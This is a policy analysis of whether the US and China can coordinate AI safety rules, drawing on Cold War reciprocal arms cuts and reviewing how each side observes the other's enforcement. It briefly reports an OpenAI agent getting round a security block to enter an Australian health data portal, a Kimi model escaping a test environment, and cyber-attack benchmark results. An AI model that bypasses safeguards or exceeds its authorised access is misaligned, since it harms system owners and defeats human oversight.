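Russia later said it had mostly kept its promises. In 2007 a Russian general reported cuts in tactical weapons of 50 percent in the air force, 60 percent in missile defence and 30 percent on nuclear submarines. Those figures are close to what Yeltsin promised, but they prove little because the total number of weapons was unknown. In 2005 the US State Department complained that Russia had not said publicly what had become of its artillery shells, mines and other weapons. The department did not show that Russia had broken its promises, and could not easily have done so without a right to inspect.

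Both countries have since moved away from what they announced. In 2023 President Putin said that Russia had supplied Belarus with Iskander missiles, which have a range of about 500 kilometres and can carry nuclear warheads. If Russia has nuclear warheads for them, that contradicts what Obukhov told Bartholomew in 1991. Also in 2023, the US Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, although Bush had removed such missiles from the fleet. Bush had promised only to keep them off "under normal circumstances", so the United States could deploy the new ones without strictly breaking his promise.

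### Fissile material in 1964

The 1991 exchange had a smaller precedent. On 20 April 1964, after exchanging private letters, President Johnson and Nikita Khrushchev simultaneously announced that they would produce less fissile material, the enriched uranium and plutonium used in nuclear weapons. Johnson said the United States would cut its production of enriched uranium by 40 percent over four years and plutonium by 20 percent, including cuts he had announced in January. Khrushchev promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors and to reduce uranium enrichment for weapons over several years. Britain said the next day that it was winding down its military production.

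Khrushchev called this a policy of mutual example. But the United States already had more material than it needed, and Britain was announcing a decision it had largely already made. Nobody could check the Soviet promise, and Khrushchev fell from power in October. Soviet capacity to produce both materials grew over the next two decades. The announcements did little harm to either side's weapons programme, which is probably why both leaders found them easy to make.

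### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, after a review by his National Security Council. He ordered the military to destroy its stocks and limited research to defence. The weapons were slow to take effect and depended on the weather, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Keeping a biological arsenal would also have shown poorer countries a cheap way to kill large numbers of people.

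Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation founded in the early 1970s that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the programme had continued.

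American restraint did not reassure the people who ran the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were still secretly making biological weapons. They could not easily have checked, because a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. The renunciation still served American interests, since the United States did not want the weapons it gave up. But it did not stop the Soviet programme, and the treaty gave the false impression that it had.

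### Was 1991 an exception?

Sceptics can argue that the initiatives depended on the collapse of the Soviet Union and so offer little guidance to rivals who expect to compete for decades. Bush justified his cuts by citing the end of the Soviet threat. Gorbachev was weak and needed Western money. In the telephone call about nuclear weapons, he mentioned that he had sent Britain's prime minister data on Soviet debts that day. The CIA thought he was using the exchange to reassert himself as a negotiating partner. Both governments also had an urgent reason to collect warheads before the Soviet Union fell apart. There were 3,429 long-range warheads alone outside Russia, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991* (2016).

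One reply is that leaders have used the same method in other periods. Kennedy's offer on atmospheric tests and the 1964 announcements came in the middle of the Cold War. In December 2001, ten years after the Soviet collapse, President George W. Bush repeated a pledge that no treaty yet required, to cut the American arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2026) reprints the speech.

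These examples show that reciprocal unilateral measures don't need a collapsing rival, but not that they can achieve as much without one. The steps of 1963 and 1964 were small. The 2001 pledge was large, but Bush made it to a Russia he described as a partner, and repeated it while announcing that he was leaving an arms treaty. The Soviet collapse therefore explains much of the scale and speed of the 1991 initiatives.

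It explains less about why the United States acted first. American officials acted because they feared that the Soviet Union might lose control of its weapons, not to reward it for good behaviour. They wanted to give Soviet leaders a reason to secure those weapons. A government could also fear that a rival might lose control of its AI systems, even if the rival was strong and the relationship was bad.

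### What carries over to AI rules

The initiatives meet the standard for implicit coordination in at least one direction, because the timing and content of Gorbachev's reply depended on Bush's cuts. Bush would have made most of those cuts anyway, so two governments can coordinate even if the first acts for purely selfish reasons. An AI safety rule adopted for domestic reasons could likewise lead the other country to adopt a matching rule, provided that someone invites it to. Bush invited the Soviets on television to match his steps, one by one. The American state laws on frontier models and China's rules contain no such invitation.

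His use of steps that didn't match the other side's also suits AI. If Washington required an assessment of biological-weapons risk before a model's release, China could respond by adding that risk to the tests it requires for filing. Neither country would have to copy the other's legal system. Officials could meet to ask each other what the new rules covered, without bargaining over them, as American and Soviet officials did in Moscow in October 1991.

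The weapons given up in 1991 had low value, which is only partly true of what AI safety rules would restrict. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology would sacrifice little, like giving up nuclear artillery, while limiting the size of training runs would be more like giving up Trident. Ladygin's objection would also apply to AI rules, because a ban on open-weight models would hurt China's developers most, while a cap on the largest training runs would mainly restrain American ones.

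Bush and Gorbachev owned the weapons they gave up and could order soldiers to remove them. Bush needed Congress to fund some of his plans, but he could take bombers off alert without a new law. Private AI companies, by contrast, can lobby against a rule or challenge it in court. China's government can pressure its companies faster than Washington can, so an American president who promised a matching step might be unable to deliver it.

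Replacing a destroyed warhead also takes time and special factories, so the American cuts of the 1990s were hard to reverse even though no treaty made them binding. By contrast, a government can suspend an AI safety rule in a day, and a developer that has paused a training run can resume it on the same chips.

The two governments failed to agree on a number of warheads, even though warheads were physical objects that someone could have counted. AI is more like the biological weapons of the 1970s, because the same laboratory can do permitted and forbidden work with the same equipment. A Chinese official who reads that an American company tested its model and found no danger is in much the same position as Alibek, who heard that the American biological weapons were gone and did not believe it.

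## Can each government see whether the other enforces its rules?

Each government can read the other's rules, but it sees much less of how the other enforces them. China publishes lists of the AI services that have completed filing, but not their test results. American companies publish more about their tests, but the incident reports they send to California are confidential. Foreign testers can get some of the missing information by examining the models themselves, which is easier with Chinese models because Chinese developers release so many weights. Neither government sees much of the other's unreleased or military models.

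### Four levels of observation

A government can look at the text of a rival's rule, the regulator's activity, the developers' compliance and the behaviour of their models, but these may not match. A town may post speed limits and never stop a driver, or most drivers may keep to the limit without any police present. Similarly, a chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow a virus shows only that its developer made it refuse, not whether the reason was a law, a customer's complaint or the developer's own policy.

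| Level | China: public | China: hidden | United States: public | United States: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule | Laws, standards, TC260 Framework | Informal instructions to companies | State laws, executive orders | Content of the classified federal cyber test |
| Regulator's activity | Filing lists, campaign totals | Refusals and private warnings | Lawsuits; yearly incident summaries from 2027 | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries |
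| Developer's compliance | Some companies' evaluation results | Assessments sent to the CAC | Safety frameworks, test summaries; Illinois audit summaries from 2028 | Blacked-out passages, most tests of internal models |
| Model's behaviour | Downloadable weights, public chatbots | Unreleased and military models | Public chatbots and programming interfaces | Weights of the leading models; unreleased and military models |

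Foreign readers can misunderstand even the public texts. Sheehan says regulatory mechanisms are "often wildly misunderstood from afar", which is one reason he wants regular talks. Enforcement and compliance are harder to observe. Cold War governments could use seismometers to detect many of each other's nuclear tests from abroad, but no instrument can detect that a company has skipped a safety test.

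### What China publishes

An American official can check a simple form of compliance, whether a public chatbot has been filed with the CAC. The chatbot has to display its filing number, and anyone can look that number up in the CAC's lists.

The lists show very little about how strict the CAC is. They include only completed filings, not applications that officials refused or sent back. They also don't distinguish a chatbot that barely reached the 90 percent pass mark from one that scored 99 percent, and neither the Interim Measures nor the test standard requires companies to publish their scores.

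The CAC also announces the results of its enforcement campaigns. In April 2025 it began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and in June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed over 960,000 pieces of illegal content. Its targets included services that had skipped filing and apps that digitally undress people in photographs. This looks like real enforcement, but the rules aim mainly at political and social risks, as Chan (2026) points out in *China is scared of AI, but not in the way US*. No binding rule requires Chinese developers to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so an American who saw the CAC enforce every rule would still not know whether developers run such tests.

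A lack of published fines is also hard to interpret because Chinese regulators may correct companies privately. An institute at Tsinghua University describes China's approach as "agile governance", in which the government works with companies and avoids heavy punishment when a nudge may work, unless the public interest is in clear danger. A regulator that follows this advice may tell a company to fix its model and never announce it, which would look the same from Washington as doing nothing.

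The delayed chatbot launches of 2023 are better evidence, because any foreign customer could see that the products were unavailable and because companies seldom give up months of sales to impress a foreign government.

Chinese developers themselves disclose little. Only five of the ten leading ones reported safety evaluation results with any release over the previous year, according to the September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. The Concordia AI survey, which covered a narrower question, also found little disclosure, with three of thirteen developers publishing their risk evaluations.

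### Testing Chinese models from outside

Many Chinese models are open-weight, so American officials can test them directly instead of relying on what the companies disclose. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking on cyber tasks, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models.

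CAISI's next test of a Kimi model was a joint project with Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes reported their first results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot was hosting the model.

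The ExploitBench test gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks a month earlier. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

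The other test simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

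UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network used in the test was easier to attack than many real ones, since it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a route deliberately built in for the attacker. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

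Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The result is better evidence of a gap in China's rules than of a failure to enforce them, because its binding rules include no test of a model's hacking ability. The result also does not show that Kimi K3's safeguards were weaker than American ones, because the testers had switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability.

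An American tester could check enforcement more directly by giving a Chinese chatbot the test that Chinese law already relies on. The tester would ask 300 questions that the national standard says a chatbot should refuse and count the refusals. If the chatbot refused 60 percent, well below the 95 percent pass mark, either it had changed since filing or the original assessment was too lenient. The tester would have to use the public service rather than downloaded weights, because a company may filter questions and answers with separate software.

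Outside tests can also miss what a model does in other conditions. The Standard reported that Kimi K3 escaped from a UK AISI test environment in August, but the institutes' joint assessment, last updated on 12 August, does not describe the escape. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes another UK AISI study, which found that open-weight models lagged further behind closed ones on some tests than on its narrow cyber tasks. Clark suspects that open-weight models can look strong but be worse at applying their skills to new problems. He co-founded Anthropic, which competes with the developers of these models. If he is right, a high score on one benchmark may exaggerate what a Chinese model can do.

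### What the United States publishes

A Chinese official can learn a lot from American companies' publications. The large developers publish safety frameworks, and with each new model they usually release a system card, a technical document that describes the model and how they tested it. SB 53 makes some of this compulsory, though parts of the required report do little more than describe the product. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* lists the release date, supported languages and types of output among the report's required contents.

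The law also makes these documents stronger evidence than a press release. A large developer can be fined for a materially false statement about its compliance, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A company could still mislead readers by leaving out its most awkward results.

Chinese state media follow American companies' disclosures closely. Global Times' *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* reports that leading American companies had repeatedly disclosed safety risks over the previous month, and that President Trump said the scenarios critics warn of would not happen. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that American companies are fairly open about the dangers and that the US government does not take the dangers seriously.

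On 28 September 2026 OpenAI apologised because one of its agents had entered an Australian government system. A week later 央视新闻 told Chinese viewers that the agent had met a security block in June while collecting medical data, then found its own way into the data portal of Australia's health statistics agency, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. Beijing can learn from such stories that American safeguards fail, but not whether an American regulator responded.

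Incident reports might show whether California enforces its rules, but they are confidential, and the state will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Until then, a Chinese official cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported, if any.

Developers also have some room to decide when they must report. The 15-day deadline starts when a company "discovers" an incident, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns company lawyers that the law does not define the word. An engineer may notice strange behaviour weeks before a manager decides it was an incident. When the guide came out, California had not yet set up its official reporting system and was giving out contact details for reports.

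No lawsuit under SB 53 appears to have become public by November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in February that it was too early to judge its effect. The lack of public lawsuits could mean that every developer has complied, that the Attorney General is investigating privately, or that nobody is checking compliance closely.

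The federal government reveals even less. The president's June order called for a classified test of cyber capabilities, so Beijing is unlikely to see the questions or the scores. Washington may change how it collects incident reports. A new federal task force has 120 days from early October to recommend what the government should do about AI, and it will probably review the reporting systems, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*.

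Beijing can learn something about American models from the joint assessment of Kimi K3. With safeguards off, the best American models turned about half of the V8 flaws into attacks that gave full control. The assessment does not cover what the federal government required of the models' developers.

### How much is one enforcement report worth?

Suppose an American official thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China truly enforces a safety rule. China then publishes a report announcing that it has punished a company for breaking it. If China enforces the rule, such a report appears with probability 0.8. If it does not, officials might publish one anyway for show, with probability 0.4. The numbers are illustrative. After reading the report, the official's belief should be

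(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.32 / 0.56, or about 57 percent.

In the game described at the start, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that the other side will hold back is above two thirds. If the official treats true enforcement as a sign that China will hold back, 57 percent is too low, and the United States still races.

Now suppose the report is harder to fake, so that China would publish it with probability only 0.1 if it were not enforcing the rule. The official's belief becomes 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.06), or about 84 percent, well above the two-thirds threshold. An official who starts from 40 percent will pass that threshold only if the report is more than three times as likely with real enforcement as without it.

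The total from a campaign against thousands of apps is fairly weak evidence of enforcement, because a government could reach a large number by closing trivial products, and a foreigner could not check most of them. If the CAC suspended DeepSeek's chatbot for failing a named test, users would notice within minutes and the company would lose money. A California lawsuit against a large developer would be similarly easy to verify, because the company would answer in open court.

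A second report helps only if it is independent of the first. Two independent reports of the weaker kind would raise the belief from 40 percent to about 73 percent. But two announcements from the same press office may both be for show, in which case the second adds almost nothing.

A lack of published enforcement reports is also evidence, but its strength depends on how often the regulator publishes them. With the first set of numbers, a year without any report would lower the official's belief that the regulator is strict from 40 to about 18 percent. Suppose instead that a strict regulator prefers private warnings and has a 30 percent chance of publishing a report that year, compared with 10 percent for a lax one. A year without a report would then lower the belief only to about 34 percent. An American official who expects Chinese regulators to act like American prosecutors will therefore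 treat a lack of fines as stronger evidence of lax enforcement than it is. A Chinese official could make the same mistake about California, where the law keeps incident reports secret and there is no known case under it.

### Who sees more?

American developers publish more about their procedures, so Beijing can learn more than Washington about what the other country's companies say they do. Washington is better placed to find out what released models can do. Anyone who downloads a Chinese model can test it for as long as they like, and can even retrain it to see what it will do without its refusals, and the developer cannot watch or stop the tests.

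Chinese testers have no such access to the leading American models. They have to send questions through the developer's interface, with its safeguards on, and the developer or the US government can cut them off, as Washington did with Mythos and Fable in June. It restored foreigners' access a few weeks later, 世界新聞網 reports. Large-scale testing could also arouse suspicion of "distillation", or training a model on another model's answers, because both require a great many questions. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, says three American agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of distilling American models.

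The American documents are probably more useful for judging enforcement than tests of open-weight models. A test shows what a model does but not why, whereas a framework states what the company promised, and a later report may show whether it kept the promise. To judge how dangerous a released model is, though, a foreign government would rather have the weights than any number of documents. But by the time outsiders have tested an open-weight model thoroughly, thousands of people may have copied it, and neither the developer nor the regulator can recall it.

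Neither government has a good view of the models that companies in the other country use internally, because American developers' summaries of internal risks are confidential and China's Interim Measures do not cover internal use. A company in either country could be using a much more capable model for research while outsiders test an older, released one.

Military use is even less visible. In September 2026 CNN reported that a US special operations analyst had used a chatbot that spring to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops were ready to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. According to Huxiu, CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said they were unaware of the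 incident. The public learned of the error from a leak months later. A similar mistake by China's armed forces would be much less likely to reach a newspaper.

### Liu Chong's call for disclosure

In late September 2026, Liu Chong argued that American companies should take the lead in disclosing information about AI risks, because most of their frontier models are closed and outsiders are increasingly worried about them. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국* (2026), from the Korean news agency Newspim, summarises his argument from a South China Morning Post report. Liu directs a centre on technology and strategy at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security. AI Safety in China calls CICIR one of the country's oldest and most respected foreign policy institutes.

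He wants governments, companies and researchers to agree on common terms first. They would decide how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. He does not ask either country to hand over its core technology or model weights. He doubts that fixed red lines can work while the technology changes so fast, and prefers responses that tighten as the danger grows.

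Common terms would make existing disclosures more useful. If an American company reported no incidents in a year, a Chinese official would want to know whether it would count a model copying its own weights as an incident, which California's definition might leave out. But the call for disclosure suits Liu's side, because Chinese companies can point to their published weights. Those weights don't show which tests a company ran before release or what it did about the results. Chinese developers, half of whom reported no safety evaluations with their releases, could also disclose more.

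### What verification could add

Independent evaluators inside the companies would do the most to make an enforcement report believable. Anthropic has advocated them, and California is considering placing state-approved verifiers on site at frontier companies under an order that Governor Newsom signed on 18 September, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. China has not proposed embedded monitors and relies on assessments and outside testing, The Standard reports. In the example above, a good evaluator would lower the chance of a false report. But Chinese officials might still distrust an evaluator approved by California, and an American company would be very unlikely to let a Chinese evaluator into its laboratory.

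Shared tests would be easier to arrange. Mark MacCarthy notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on satellite monitoring, inspection techniques and exchanges of missile data. He suggests that American and Chinese specialists exchange ways of testing whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two governments would exchange good practice in testing models before release, though he made no commitment to limit the technology. Sheehan would share methods that improve safety far more than capability. He thinks even an adversary should have, for example, a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

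With a common test, American officials could spot-check Chinese companies' claims. If Moonshot published a score for an open-weight model, CAISI could download the model, run the same test and compare the results. If several scores matched, CAISI would have some reason to believe the scores Moonshot reported for its closed models. The method works less well for Chinese testers, because they cannot download GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

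Companies could also commit themselves to test results without publishing them. A developer would post a cryptographic fingerprint of its confidential report, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After an accident, inspectors could use the code to confirm that the report they received was the one the company had written before release, but not that the tests were honest.

All of these methods depend on the developer admitting that the model exists. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its power use gives a rough idea of how much computing it does. But an outside observer can hardly tell whether the developer tested a model carefully for months after training it or didn't test it at all.

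## Has either government changed its rules because of the other's?

Neither government appears to have tightened its rules for AI developers because the other did. American officials often cite China, but usually as a reason to regulate less, and they tend to be referring to China's technical progress rather than its laws. Chinese policy has swung between control and growth mainly for domestic reasons. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents, but neither has promised to change its domestic rules as a result.

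### The China argument in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer argues that talk of a race has distorted debates about AI governance in both countries.

In November 2025 President Trump called for a single federal AI standard in place of state laws, warning that China could otherwise "easily catch" the United States, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thinks China Can Beat US in the AI Race* (2025). About three weeks later he signed the December order against state AI laws. The Senate, however, had voted 99 to 1 that July against freezing state AI laws for ten years, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*.

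In June 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said Chinese models were perhaps three to six months behind American ones and worried that fear could end up "crippling" progress, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*. If the lead is three months, a 90-day review before release could use up all of it, and a 30-day review could use up a third. The actual loss would be smaller, because a developer can keep working on its next model during the review.

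This reasoning might explain why an early draft of the president's June 2026 order gave the government 90 days with a new model, while the final version gave it at most 30. But no official appears to have publicly named China as the reason, and developers had commercial reasons to want a shorter wait. Even if China was the reason, officials would have been reacting to the speed of Chinese developers, not to the rules those developers follow.

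The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of several American AI companies called for slower development. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves (Qi, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, 2026). Trump called the efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" and said that only China was happy about it (The Korea Times, *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI*, 2026).

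The closest thing to an American reaction to Chinese rules is the August 2026 decision to leave open-weight models out of the government's voluntary tests. If Ryan Fedasiuk is right that officials wanted to spare American developers a burden their Chinese competitors would not face, the United States did less because it expected China to do nothing.

Some Americans say they would accept a slowdown once the United States was further ahead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody had a clear answer. Benchmarks consistently put Chinese models months behind, but people who fear China can always point to something else, such as its electricity supply. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry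 uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. A new Chinese safety rule would do little to counter that argument, which is about Chinese capability.

### Does China have guardrails?

Trump's tone changed in November 2026, after the Democrats won the midterm elections. In September he had told Fox News that "President Xi is the guardrail" and that "you can do anything in China", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. In November he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, as long as regulation did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*.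 He also said that "China has no guardrails, by the way", Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports.

This is wrong about Chinese law, which generally requires public chatbots to have a safety assessment and a filing before launch. American federal law has no such requirement. The technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* that the Interim Measures also apply to training, because they cover how a provider handles and labels its data.

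A narrower claim would be close to the truth, since China's binding rules do not yet require tests for the main frontier risks. Zhao notes that the TC260 Framework calls for developers to check safety during training but gives outside evaluators no right to be present. US federal law does not require such tests either, and the Trump administration has tried to override the state laws that come closest to requiring them.

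Trump cannot be restraining American developers in response to Chinese rules he thinks don't exist. China's national test standard had been in force for a year when he gave the interview, and version 3.0 of the TC260 Framework had been out for about two months. Neither seems to have affected his view. Still, he objected to rules that would leave the United States behind, which suggests he might accept some limits if he believed China had similar ones.

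### What moves Chinese policy

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and Sheehan describe Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle between control and growth. They say the government's choice depends on how it rates China's technology against other countries' and on the state of the economy. From 2017 to early 2020, it invested heavily and regulated little. A crackdown followed until late 2022, in which the Communist Party reasserted control over technology companies. By July 2025, DeepSeek's success had restored leaders' confidence in Chinese AI, but the economy remained weak. Singer and Sheehan say this was the first time since 2017 that the two factors had moved in opposite directions, which made Beijing's next steps harder to predict.

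The two factors in this account do not include American safety rules, but American technology affects the first. A slowdown in the United States could therefore influence Chinese rules indirectly. It might make Chinese leaders feel less far behind and freer to demand more of their own companies, but they might equally use the time to catch up. Singer and Sheehan wrote before the slowdown debate of 2026, so their paper does not settle which is more likely.

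Chinese officials do react to American rules aimed at China. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, complained in the CAC's journal that some countries cite national security to deny others advanced technology. The Insider, a Russian news site citing the Washington Post, reports that Beijing has responded to American chip controls by developing its own processors. In 2025 China also put export controls on rare earths in response to American tariffs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

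On 16 November 2026 the Trump administration restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two governments plainly watch each other's trade rules and respond with similar measures, but there is no comparable exchange over safety rules for developers.

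### Beijing's view of a slowdown

Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, describe how China responded to American proposals to slow AI development. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies said that safety might require slower progress. Chinese media covered some of these statements, but the Chinese government did not comment.

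On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, often called "pacing". He argued that American companies could slow down only as far as their lead over China allowed. To protect that lead, he wanted tighter controls on chip exports and a crackdown on Chinese distillation of American models.

Two days later a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that China Daily, another state newspaper, accused American companies of trying "to blunt China's AI advance", win favourable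 policies at home and keep investors interested. Chinese experts in Qi's article said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused both aimed to contain China.

The essay was a poor test of whether China would reciprocate. Osgood's method calls for a first step that the rival can see as friendly, but Amodei combined his first step with measures to hold China back. He also runs a company and could not speak for the US government, and the US president rejected the idea within two days.

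Sheehan and Zhuang found that official criticism was mostly about how Amodei described China and only briefly addressed pacing. They argue that if someone proposes a technology policy while attacking the Communist Party, the Party will respond to the attack. They found Chinese technologists and policy experts more often sceptical than opposed, with some doubting Amodei's motives and others doubting that a slowdown was feasible. In conversation, some influential members of China's AI policy community said they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response.

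Outsiders cannot check those conversations, and interest among advisers does not amount to government policy. Sheehan and Zhuang themselves say that the wider community is in no way embracing a slowdown. But better evidence, such as an American slowdown without new sanctions, could persuade sceptics. Even China Daily wrote that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone".

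### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the technology's risks, while the Chinese wanted the United States to lift its chip restrictions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех*. The governments held no further meetings on AI under President Biden.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time China had said so, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that an official Chinese summary included the same point, so both sides put the commitment on record.

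AI came up again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On the way home he said the two countries would probably work together on limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could seek an understanding because its companies were winning, and he wanted a protocol to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state groups. Kommersant reported at the time that China had not confirmed any of this.

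On 21 May Trump repeated that he had discussed safeguards with Xi and indicated that he had delayed signing his executive order on AI (Guldogan 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China's Xi*). He signed it on 2 June. The talks in Beijing could have influenced the order, but Guldogan does not connect the two.

In September Bessent met his Chinese counterpart in New York, mainly to discuss AI. He proposed that each country notify the other of certain incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). On 24 September, the day of the Washington summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". If both governments preferred no new limits, they would have had an understanding not to restrain their developers. But at the White House that day, Xi said AI must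 always stay under human control, though he proposed no specific limit.

The White House then announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that its purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and that the next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both the dialogue and the channel, and said it respected the American wording without adopting it. A ministry spokesperson later called the dialogue an "important pathway", but also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

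Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the governments did not say which incidents the channel was for. Experts gave VOA different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese university's server and did no damage, Washington would have to tell Beijing under Triolo's definition but probably not under Chan's.

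### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This was the closest American officials had come to connecting the talks with domestic rules, which already address pre-release testing in both countries. But exchanging practices would not oblige either government to adopt them. Bessent also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports.

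Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI. The claim comes from an NBC interview in which Trump said he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Asked what "minimum" meant, he said they "didn't get into the definition".

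That is at most a shared opinion, because without a definition nobody could tell whether either country had kept to it. The Chinese readout called for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to The Straits Times. Xinhua's summary, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), is similar. Beijing does not mention minimum guardrails in either report.

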